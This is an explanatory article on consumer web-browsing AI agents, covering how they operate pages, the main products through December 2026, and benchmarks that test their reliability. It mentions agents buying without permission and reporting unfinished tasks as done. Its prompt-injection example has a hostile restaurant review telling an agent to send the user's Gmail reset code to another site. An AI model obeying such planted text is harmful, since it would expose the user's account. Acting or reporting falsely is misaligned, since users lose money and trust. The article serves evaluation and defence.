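# Consumer Web-Browsing AI Agents: How Their Reliability and Safeguards Are Tested

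## What consumer browsing agents are and how they operate a website

A consumer web-browsing agent, or browsing agent, is an AI product that operates websites for an ordinary user. The user types a request in plain language, and the agent opens pages, clicks buttons, types into fields and submits forms until it has a result or needs help. Jacob Bank, a vice president of product at Google, used one to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. Chatbots could already read and summarize web pages, but a browsing agent can also make changes on a website, such as placing an order, sending a message or booking an appointment, often inside an account where the user is signed in.

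Every consumer browsing agent combines a model with a harness. The model is the AI system that interprets the page and picks the next step. It produces only text, so it cannot click anything by itself. The harness is the software that shows the model the page, offers it a set of actions, carries out the one it picks and ends the attempt. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, together with the recorded pages and actions. A test result always applies to the model and harness together, because the same model can do better or worse in a different harness. OpenAI's first browsing model, for example, scored higher on a test of general computer use when the company allowed it more steps per task.

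### The action loop

Each run is a loop, which *Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. The harness captures the page, as a screenshot in OpenAI's case, and adds it to the model's context, the material available to the model at that moment. The model writes out its reasoning about the next step, using current and past screenshots and actions, then outputs an action such as clicking, scrolling or typing. The harness performs that action in the browser and captures the updated page. The loop stops when the model judges the task complete or requires user input.

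The harness can present a page to the model as a screenshot, as code or text, or as an accessibility tree. A screenshot works on any site that a person can use by eye, but the model has to work out exactly where to click. The page's code or text is precise but long, and may include text that no visitor would see on the screen. The accessibility tree is a structured outline of headings, buttons and labeled fields that browsers build for screen readers. Manic (2026), in *The Agentic Browser Landscape in 2026*, describes a Microsoft developer tool that uses snapshots of this outline instead of screenshots, which makes it faster and lets it work with models that cannot process images. However, the outline's quality depends on the site's labeling, and the model has little information about what an unlabeled button does. Products can combine these methods. The permissions listed in Anthropic's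 *Get started with Claude in Chrome* include one for reading the text of a page and another for taking screenshots, clicking and typing.

Booking a restaurant table shows how the loop works and the many points where it can fail. For Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?*, reporter Nicholas De Leon asked three products for a table for two at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson at 7 p.m. that Saturday. An agent has to turn such a request into a city, a cuisine, a party size and a calendar date before it can search. Perplexity's browser, Comet, made a mistake at this step and searched for restaurants in the Caribbean before correcting itself.

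Next the agent opens a booking site, though some websites block automated browsers. If the page loads, the agent sets the date, time and party size one control at a time, capturing the page again after each action. A click on the wrong day causes a lasting error only if the model fails to detect it in the next capture. Agents can also get stuck. Copilot Mode in Microsoft's Edge browser was stuck for more than two minutes on De Leon's first attempt and never finished, but it succeeded on the second.

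Choosing a restaurant exposes the agent to a different danger, because strangers write the reviews and comments it reads. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an agent that, while looking for a place for a group dinner, finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to another website. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text or images in web content as instructions even though the user did not give them. It is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as input and has to work out which carries the user's authority.

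The last step is to fill in the user's contact details and press the button that confirms the booking. All three products asked De Leon for his details at this point, but they may not always stop in the right place. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that its agent might complete a purchase without permission or ask the user to take over a step that it can normally do. It might also report a task as done when it is not, which is perhaps the most awkward error for someone who was not watching. Google's terms leave the user responsible for all of these outcomes, including unexpected purchases.

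Small error rates add up over a run. If a booking takes 20 actions and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, the whole run succeeds 0.98²⁰ of the time, or about 67%. Real runs can do better because the loop lets the model spot a wrong page and go back, as Comet did with the Caribbean, but recovery takes time. Comet needed nearly three minutes for the booking, and ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, needed about 90 seconds. De Leon found the restaurant app on his phone just as easy and arguably faster than any of the agents.

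### Where the browser runs and what it can reach

A website recognizes a returning user by cookies, small pieces of data it stores in the browser after sign-in. An agent using a browser that holds those cookies can open the user's mail or shopping account without a password. Where the browser runs therefore matters a good deal, and the products take three main forms.

In the first form, the agent has its own browser on the company's computers. ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks, includes one. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it does not use the open tabs, history, saved passwords or existing sign-ins of the browser on the user's device, so it can access the user's accounts only as the user signs in to each site. At a sign-in page the agent pauses, and the user enters the password in a separate form whose contents the model does not receive. MacStories'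 *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the browser keeps the cookies but not the password, so later tasks can use the same session until it expires or the user clears it. As recently as July 2026, an earlier version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ruled out both sign-in and payment. A cloud browser can keep working after the user turns off the computer, but a website may block it even when the same page opens normally on the user's own device.

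Of the forms a browsing agent can take, an extension or built-in feature of the user's existing browser requires the least effort from the user and starts with the most access. Google's auto browse, a feature of Chrome, can open every site that the user can, including those where the user is signed in. With the user's permission, it can also have Google Password Manager fill in other logins without passing the passwords to the model. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the clicks take place on the user's device while the model runs in the cloud. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes two levels of access for OpenAI's Chrome extension. In Chat mode, the extension can read the open tabs, and in Work mode it can also type, click and submit inside them.

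A separate AI browser replaces Chrome or Safari. It starts with none of the user's data, but in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI invited new users to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history. The browser's maker can also restrict the agent inside it. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in Atlas could not download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer, and the user could start it in a logged-out mode that ignored existing cookies.

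Products that take the same form can still get different kinds of access to an account. De Leon asked the same three products to summarize the last five emails in a Gmail account he had set up for testing. Atlas and Comet are both separate browsers, but Atlas had him sign in and then opened the messages one by one on the screen, while Comet asked him to connect the account through OAuth, the system behind "Sign in with Google" buttons, which gives a service ongoing access. Edge asked for one-time permission to use a tab where he was already signed in.

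Companies now also combine the forms. Google's assistant Gemini Spark can start a task in the user's own Chrome and may move it to a remote browser if the user shuts the laptop. The ChatGPT desktop app contains a browser that runs on the user's machine but keeps its own cookies, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing sign-ins. What an agent can reach therefore depends on which browser a particular run used, and can't be determined from the product's name alone.

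In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet disguises automated browsing as the activity of a person using Chrome. Perplexity answered that the agent acts with the user's credentials and permission. The case was still open when Manic described it in March 2026.

### The products, from Operator to December 2026

Anthropic released the underlying technique to developers in October 2024, in a public beta that let its model Claude operate a computer through screenshots and input commands. OpenAI released its first version for consumers, Operator, on January 23, 2025, as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator worked in a remote browser with a virtual mouse and keyboard. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT agent, a mode inside ChatGPT, according to a note later added to *Introducing Operator* (2025).

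Competitors arrived within months (the dates here are from Manic's timeline). Amazon introduced Nova Act in March 2025, though it was a kit for developers who build agents rather than a consumer product. Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025, and Microsoft added Copilot Mode to Edge the same month. Anthropic began a limited preview of its extension, then named Claude for Chrome, in August and opened it to more paid plans in December. Opera launched Neon, a separate browser built for agents, in September. OpenAI followed with Atlas in October, at first only for Mac computers. Google added auto browse to Chrome on January 28, 2026. According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, it was available only to American subscribers on the two most expensive plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra.

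Atlas lasted less than a year. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives July 9, 2026 as the planned date for announcing its end and August 9 as the day it would stop working. It directs users to the desktop app and the Chrome extension. OpenAI has also withdrawn ChatGPT agent in favor of ChatGPT Work. Much of the evidence therefore concerns products that are no longer available. A score for Operator or Atlas describes a particular model in a particular harness, and it applies to their successors only by analogy.

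As of December 2026, OpenAI offers a cloud browser, a browser in its desktop app and a Chrome extension. The cloud browser comes with every paid plan except Go, the cheapest. Anyone with a ChatGPT plan can install the extension, but Rijo could not establish whether every plan lets it control tabs. Google brought auto browse to Android phones in the United States during the summer (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*), and on December 3 extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. As of August, Google's limit was 20 multi-step tasks a day on the Pro plan and 200 on Ultra. Anthropic's extension, now named Claude in Chrome, comes with every paid Claude plan but does not run on phones or in other browsers.

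Perplexity also still offers Comet and updated the iPhone version in October, according to *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo* (Cubbins, 2026). A month earlier, the company had started requiring what it calls Computer credits for the browser's central feature, its ability to operate pages. Paying subscribers objected, according to *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026). The information on Edge and Neon is older. In March 2026, Manic listed Edge's Copilot Mode as free, with its booking functions still in preview, and Neon at $19.90 a month.

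### Four questions about an agent

People who ask whether these products work may be asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one is little evidence about the others.

Most tests measure whether the agent finishes the task. They report a success rate, which is the share of tasks that a human or an automatic judge counts as complete. The rate depends on what the judge accepts as complete. For example, Atlas took De Leon's booking as far as the final confirmation and then needed his contact details. Testers could reasonably disagree about whether to count that as a success, since the booking had not yet been made.

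An agent may not complete the same task every time. In January 2025, OpenAI published a small table of repeated trials with Operator. The agent succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts at putting a grocery list into a to-do app, 9 of 10 at finding a deal on a particular soda, and 3 of 10 at finding a townhouse in Seattle that met several conditions. It succeeded in 8 of 10 searches for a London concert hall when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters, and in 3 of 10 without that help. The model is long out of date, and ten attempts is a small sample, but a user who tried the townhouse search once could have concluded either that the agent could do it or that it couldn't.

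An agent can complete a task and also do something the user didn't want, such as ordering two of an item or giving personal details to a site that didn't need them. OpenAI's examples of unintended actions range from a typo in an email to the permanent deletion of an important document. A success rate can miss such side effects if the judge checks only for the requested result. The usual remedy is to have the agent stop and ask the user, which can slow the task down. When De Leon asked Edge to compare two laptops, it requested permission just to browse Samsung's website, and the task took six and a half minutes.

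Testing whether an agent resists prompt injection from hostile pages is very different from testing for ordinary errors such as buying the wrong item, although OpenAI classed both as model mistakes. Ordinary errors occur at some rate on ordinary pages, and a large enough sample of tasks will reveal that rate. An attacker, however, chooses the page and the wording, and can keep trying until something works. An agent could therefore book a thousand tables on honest websites without an error and still send a password reset code to an attacker who hid the right sentence in a restaurant review.

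## Controlled tests on copies of websites

Researchers often host their own copies or imitations of websites, called simulated sites, and test agents on them. If they instead had an agent place a hundred orders with a real shop to measure how often it succeeds, the shop would charge for every order, its prices and stock might change between orders, and it might block the agent partway through. On a simulated site, nobody loses money if the agent buys the wrong thing, and researchers can reset the site to the same starting point before each run and read its stored data afterwards to see what the agent changed. They also stage many prompt injection attacks on simulated sites, where a stolen password is worthless.

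Simulated sites also let testers run experiments in which they change a single button or label, leave everything else alone and repeat the task many times. A consistent difference in the agent's behavior then comes from that change. On a live site, meaning a real public website that the testers do not control, an agent might behave differently from one day to the next because the layout or the search results have changed.

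### A WebArena task from instruction to check

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and the back office of an online store. They used the kind of open-source software that runs real sites, filled it with data sampled from real sites, and added a map and a copy of the English Wikipedia. Some of the benchmark's 812 tasks require the agent to find a fact, such as when the user last bought shampoo. Others are state-changing tasks, which alter something on the website's servers, such as an order, a review or a setting.

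One state-changing task instructs the agent to post a question on the forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to find the forum's New York section and submit the question there. A script then checks that the latest post's address contains "/f/nyc", which identifies the New York section, and that its text contains "a car in NYC". If both checks pass, the task counts as complete, whatever steps the agent took. Zhou and colleagues preferred this to comparing the agent's clicks with a model answer, because most tasks can be done in several ways.

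The check is objective but narrow. It would reject a post that asked "Do I need a car in New York City?" because the required words are missing, and accept one that followed those words with nonsense. Some fact-finding tasks have answers that can be written in many ways, such as "2h58min" or "2 hour 58 minutes". For these, WebArena used GPT-4 to decide whether the agent's answer meant the same as the reference answer.

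The best agent in 2023, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170, and half of their failures came from misreading the instruction or leaving something out. GPT-4's overall score fell to 11.70% when its prompt included a line telling it to stop if a task seemed impossible, and it gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks.

### What WebArena-Verified corrected

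A faulty check produces a wrong score even if the website works perfectly. For *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow kept the original sites but reviewed every task, reference answer and check by hand. Some of the original checks tested only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent could pass without giving the user the information on that page. The corrected version requires the agent to report what kind of task it performed and to return any data in a fixed format.

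For example, one task is to count the successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns a list of months and counts, and the checker converts "Jan" and "January" to the same form before comparing the list with the correct one. This comparison doesn't need a language model, so the same answer always gets the same score. For tasks that involve visiting or changing pages, the checker reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the site. Testers can save the log and score the run again later, even if the websites are no longer running.

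*WebArena Verified*, the paper on the revision, reports about 11% fewer false negatives (completed tasks that the check marks as failures) for the one agent tested. The paper describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, but ServiceNow's documentation gives 258, so a score on that subset means little unless the version is stated.

The new checks can also miss a completed task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that can create a forum post without going through the browser. The post appears on the forum, but the checker misses it because it looks for the request that a browser would have sent. This matters less for consumer browsing agents, which send such requests when they click and submit forms. Even a fixed benchmark can be hard to reproduce in full. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 tasks because the necessary Wikipedia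 data could not be downloaded.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports that GPT-5.4 had a success rate of 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, up from 65.4% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 used both screenshots and the structure of the page. Both models are several releases old, so the best current result is probably higher. The students' 78.24% is only roughly comparable, since they attempted a sample of the uncorrected tasks.

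Agents do worse on a broader set of simulated sites. *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 web applications, and some require the agent to use audio or video. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the 300 tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The gap between 67.3% and 37.0% shows that a good score on WebArena's few sites doesn't guarantee a good score on others, but it doesn't measure how much harder the newer tasks are. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, which collects results from many benchmarks, warns against comparing scores across them because their tasks and pass criteria differ.

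### REAL and its imitations of consumer websites

Much of WebArena concerns office work, such as managing software projects or a store's catalog. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, uses sites closer to what consumer agents are sold for. It has 112 tasks on imitations of 11 popular websites, including Omnizon (Amazon), Staynb (Airbnb), OpenDining (OpenTable), GoMail (Gmail) and UDriver (Uber). One task is to book the London apartment where the user last stayed, for given dates and only if its rating is high enough, and then send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier visit.

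REAL holds constant everything that would normally vary, including prices, availability and the date. The user is already signed in, and there are no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Each site saves its data in the browser instead of on a server. After a task that requires changing this data, a script compares the data from before and after the run and checks that every required change matches exactly. For tasks that ask for information, a language model grades the agent's answer against written criteria. If a task combines the two, the agent must pass both checks.

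Checking for an exact match can produce a wrong verdict. *WAREX* (2025), a study of how agents cope with faulty websites, used REAL's automatic judge because it was more accurate than the scripted check of saved data. A script always gives the same verdict on the same data, but that verdict can be wrong if the script's author overlooked an acceptable way to do the task.

With REAL's basic harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 41.07% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.39% and GPT-4o 14.29%. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, completed 7.14% (eight tasks). People who had never seen the sites completed 96.42% with three minutes per task, so the tasks were not unreasonable.

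Garg and colleagues also read the recorded runs to see what went wrong. Agents often relied on their memory of what they had done rather than on what was on the page. One had to buy two items on Omnizon but clicked the wrong button for the second, then checked out with only one item in the cart and treated the task as complete. On UDriver, agents opened the menu for scheduling a later ride and could not get back. The action loop is supposed to let agents recover from such mistakes, but in both cases they did not.

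Later results on REAL are higher, but it is hard to tell how much agents have improved. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) tested an agent that stores procedures from earlier experience and reuses them. With this memory, its average score across several models rose from 40.3% to 44.1%. A collection of results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.7% and GPT-5 at 61.8%. It also has two entries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, at 41.1% and 71.8%, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads the older model by about 34 or 3 percentage points, depending on the entry. Because the model is the same in both entries, the difference must come from the harness, the tasks or the scoring. The collection covers 233 items, not 112, and allows for missing results, so the two entries may not cover the same tasks.

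### Manipulative page designs

The test sites in WebArena and REAL are not designed to mislead the agent, but many live websites mislead visitors with dark patterns, which are page designs that push people into choices that benefit the site. For example, a shop may add a warranty to the cart without asking. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by consumer protection agencies, in which nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined had at least one possible dark pattern. Dark patterns target human visitors and, unlike prompt injections, contain no instructions for the agent.

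Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena to test how agents respond to dark patterns. It consists of a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns that testers can switch on and off separately. A logging program records the agent's clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, and a set of rules determines whether the agent completed the task and whether it fell for the dark pattern. For example, when a dark pattern puts a warranty in the cart, the agent falls for it if it clicks the checkout button without removing the warranty.

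The main experiment tested six agents, all using GPT-4o. Four were commercial products (Skyvern, BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) and two were research agents from WebArena and its image-based counterpart, VisualWebArena. Each agent attempted 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each. On average, agents fell for the dark pattern 41% of the time, with rates from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern.

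Agents that rarely fell for dark patterns mostly did so for reasons other than caution. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings of runs in which the weaker agents avoided the dark pattern but failed the task. In most of them, the agent got stuck or failed before it reached the dark pattern. BrowserUse completed the most tasks on pages without dark patterns (76.3%), but it fell for 69.3% of the dark patterns. BrowserUse and Skyvern tended to clear any obstacle by the quickest route, which was often the one the site was designed to encourage. None of the six agents both finished the task and avoided the dark pattern in more than 21.6% of runs.

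The results also depended on the model. The testers repeated the experiment on three of the agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rate of falling for a dark pattern was 51.3% with GPT-4o, 53.8% with Claude and 65.8% with Gemini. Claude had the highest share of runs that both finished the task and avoided the dark pattern, at 23.6%.

A dark pattern that failed on its own could succeed when combined with others. BrowserUse ignored a political advertisement when it was the only dark pattern on the news site. When the site also showed three obstructive pop-ups, the agent clicked the "donate now" button, even though its task was only to retrieve the first sentence of an article. The agent ran without vision, so it worked from the page's code and could interact with elements behind a pop-up that a person would have had to close first.

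Warnings in the prompt helped somewhat. In a small trial with two scenarios, step-by-step instructions for avoiding the specific dark pattern reduced the rate by 31.8%, to 43.0%. General advice to be careful helped less. Users are unlikely to know in advance which trap a site contains, so warnings would help less in practice than the step-by-step instructions did in the trial.

The 41% figure gives clicking "Accept All Cookies" the same weight as buying an unwanted warranty, though many people would accept the cookies themselves to get on with their shopping. The models tested are now old, and none of the six agents is one of the main consumer products, so the figure is not an estimate for Chrome's auto browse or Claude in Chrome. The more useful finding is that an agent can score well on ordinary tasks because it clicks through whatever is in its way.

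### How shopping agents choose among products

A shop can also influence an agent without deceiving it, by how it orders and labels its listings. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured these effects with ACES, a simulated shop. The agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and has to pick one for a typical person. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

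The testers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products' positions, randomly assigned the labels "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining", and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Good products were therefore no more likely than bad ones to appear in the top row or carry a label, so the testers could separate the effect of each feature from product quality.

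They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard method in economics for analyzing choices. It gives each product *j* a score *U<sub>j</sub>*, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks the product is

P(*j*) = exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*U<sub>k</sub>*)

where the sum runs over all eight products. Adding an amount *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(*b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.060, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises them to 2.9 to 9, or a chance of about 24%.

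The table shows the agent's chance of choosing a product after one change to it, starting from a 10% chance. The first three rows are from Allouah and colleagues, and the last is calculated from their price coefficients for a 10% price increase.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
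| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All three models tended to choose cheaper and better-rated products, as a sensible shopper would, but they also favored products in the top row, which doesn't help the user. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it appeared in the middle of the top row as when it appeared in the bottom right corner. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could charge about twice as much without losing sales. With Gemini, the seller could charge only about 17% more. GPT-4.1 also favored the first column, while Claude favored the middle two.

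Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. The position bias also remained when the agent received the products as a plain text list, so it didn't come from how the model read the screenshot. But telling the agents to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label.

In tests that had a right answer, the newest models almost never made a mistake when the user set a budget or named a color or brand. They did worse when one product was slightly better and the user hadn't told them what to look for. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 15.1% of the time. Users can therefore expect better choices if they state what matters to them than if they just ask for a good product.

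Sellers could exploit these preferences. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features, and compared sales over 200 trials before and after. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Only a quarter of the rewrites had a statistically significant effect, and the largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover.

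The exact numbers may change as models are updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. The shop was also much simpler than a real one, with no product pages to open and no second page of results. Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers, though they cite other research in which people also favored products higher on the page. Their experiment shows that position and labels can change an agent's choice, but it does not show that an agent chooses worse than its user would.

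### What simulated sites leave out

Resetting a site makes its behavior repeatable, but the agent may still act differently from one run to the next. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on 10 simulated sites that always respond the same way to the same actions. Two runs can still differ because a model's output is partly random, or because the company that provides the model changes something. Ersoy and colleagues therefore ran each scenario three times.

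A copy also preserves only part of the original. Ersoy and colleagues found that attempts to clone sites such as Amazon often lost the sign-in, search and filter functions, so they built their own sites. A simulated shop usually has one layout, while a real shop's layout may change without notice. Eleven or even 20 websites are a tiny sample of the web, and an agent developed using them may do worse on an unfamiliar airline or pharmacy site.

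Real websites also break down. *WAREX* (Kara et al.) added common website failures to WebArena, REAL and a third benchmark, and success rates dropped significantly on all three. REAL can simulate some failures itself, such as a slow connection or a ride service that can't find a driver, but only those its developers thought to include.

For consumers, the most important things missing from website copies are bot defenses and real accounts. WebArena and REAL leave out CAPTCHAs by design, and REAL starts with the user signed in. On a live site, an agent may have to get past a sign-in page, a code sent to the user's phone and a bank's fraud check before it can pay. Agents complete a much smaller share of purchases on live sites than their scores on copies suggest.

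## Tests on live websites that stop short of a transaction

Other researchers test agents on live sites but use only tasks that don't create an order or booking, such as finding a recipe, comparing two cars or filtering a list of flights. The agent has to deal with the same menus, advertisements and pop-ups as a human visitor. However, testers can't reset a live site or read its stored data to check the result, and the correct answer may change from one week to the next. A person or a language model has to judge from the record of each run whether the agent succeeded.

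### WebVoyager and the scores near 90%

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking.com, Google Flights, ESPN and Allrecipes. The researchers adapted some tasks from an older dataset and had GPT-4 Turbo write others, which they checked. In one task, the agent has to find the closest Apple store to a Los Angeles zip code where a particular iPad cover is available for pickup. The test leaves out websites that require a login or a CAPTCHA.

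Of the tasks, 22.3% have a fixed list of correct answers. The rest are open-ended, such as writing a summary, or depend on information that changes, such as the price of a flight. People therefore judged the runs from the screenshots and actions. He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images, as an automatic judge, and its verdicts matched people's 85.3% of the time. The researchers' own agent completed 59.1% of the tasks.

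Developers soon reported much higher scores, including 87% for Operator, 89% for BrowserUse and up to 90.5% for Project Mariner, a browsing agent from Google DeepMind. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple agent to check how much skill these scores required. It searched Google, opened one result and looked for the answer on that page, without using the website's menus, filters or forms. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so more than half of a 90% score could come from tasks that don't require an agent to operate a website.

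*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) checked all 643 tasks by hand and found other problems. About 15% ask for facts that a model may already know or can easily look up, such as the world record for the men's 100 meters. More than 75 contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. Testers have chosen their own replacements, but later dates can be harder to select because the agent has to click through more months of a calendar. One task tells the agent to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, although it was only meant to have the agent find one.

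Some developers changed the test before running it. BrowserUse's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues considered many of them difficult but possible. Skyvern's developers replaced a request for a five-star cookie recipe with one for a recipe rated at least 4.5. BrowserUse's developers also rechecked the runs that their automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, but not those marked as passed, so their corrections could only raise the score.

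Akkil and colleagues then wrote a revised version with 535 tasks, which name the website the agent must use and set dates relative to the day of the test. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original. It succeeded on every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com. Its runs took between 29 seconds and about 23 minutes. Some of the drop comes from the revision itself, which replaced easy tasks with harder ones and counts an answer found on a different website as a failure. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent, Agent-E.

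The original WebVoyager can no longer distinguish the best agents. Steel.dev lists a system using Claude Fable 5 that completed 610 of 615 tasks.

### How Online-Mind2Web was built

Xue and colleagues built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, from tasks written by people rather than by a model. Their main source was Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of tasks that crowd workers wrote for popular websites. Xue and colleagues examined a random sample of 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had an outdated reference solution. Any test on live sites will deteriorate in this way unless someone maintains it.

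They then dropped tasks that had ambiguous instructions or that the website no longer supported, as well as websites whose bot protection could stop an agent. The finished test has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Of these tasks, 167 come from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten versions of its tasks, 34 come from a later live version of the dataset, and 75 are new. Many are ordinary errands, such as finding boys' infant pajamas under $40 at Macy's, working out the cost of sending a three-pound package by FedEx, or finding dermatologists within 10 miles who accept a particular insurance plan.

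Each task's difficulty is rated by how many steps a person needed to complete it. The 83 easy tasks took up to five steps, the 143 medium tasks six to ten, and the 74 hard tasks eleven or more. The search-only agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, including nearly half of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones.

In the main experiment, agents started on the specified website and were told not to use Google Search. OSU NLP, the Ohio State University research group that runs the public leaderboard, still requires agents to start on the specified website. Xue and colleagues promised to replace tasks that stop working with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but scores from different dates may not cover exactly the same tasks.

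### The results from 2025 and the errors behind them

At least two people judged every run by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares their verdicts with the WebVoyager scores that Akkil and colleagues collected from developers.

| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported by developers | Online-Mind2Web, judged by people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | – | 56.3% |
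| SeeAct | – | 30.7% |
| BrowserUse | 89% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | – | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |

BrowserUse had the highest WebVoyager score in the table, but on Online-Mind2Web it did no better than SeeAct, a research agent from early 2024. Companies have since reported much higher scores for newer agents.

The six agents also ran under different conditions. SeeAct, BrowserUse and Agent-E all used GPT-4o and were limited to 25 steps. Claude 3.7 was limited to 50 steps and ran with extended thinking turned off, while Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. A newer model can considerably raise an old harness's score. Princeton University's page on *SeeAct* lists a score of 42.33% with GPT-5. Princeton has since paused adding new models to its *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard to focus on measuring reliability.

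Success rates fell sharply as tasks got longer, as would be expected if small errors add up over a run. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks and Operator 83.1%. The six agents' average success rate dropped 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and another 15.4 points from medium to hard. A user who has seen an agent handle several short requests could therefore easily overestimate its chance of completing a longer one.

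Most of Operator's failures came from small details. Filtering and sorting errors accounted for 57.7% of them, and navigation errors for another 19.6%. Asked to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012, Operator set the filter to 2001 to 2012. In another run, it failed to set a slider for flights arriving between 8 and 11 p.m. Agents also left out steps, such as pressing "Submit" after filling in a form. Such mistakes are hard for the user to notice because the agent still returns a plausible list of cars or flights.

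The weaker agents often typed the whole request into a search box instead of using the website's filters, and they sometimes reported results that didn't meet the user's conditions. For example, when BrowserUse had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, it listed one Honda in Wisconsin and another in California as if they were nearby.

Operator did better partly because it checked its own work. It once selected a blue blazer instead of a black one, noticed the mistake and corrected it. The checking also made it slow. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some difficult tasks took up to 44 minutes.

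### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

It takes people a long time to review hundreds of runs, so Xue and colleagues also developed an automatic judge, WebJudge. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists its key points, which are the requirements stated in it. For the Mercedes task, these would include the make, the model years and sorting by highest price.
2. The model describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots rated 3 or higher. A long run may have too many screenshots for the model to process together, while the last one alone may not show whether the agent set a filter earlier.
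3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns a verdict of success or failure.

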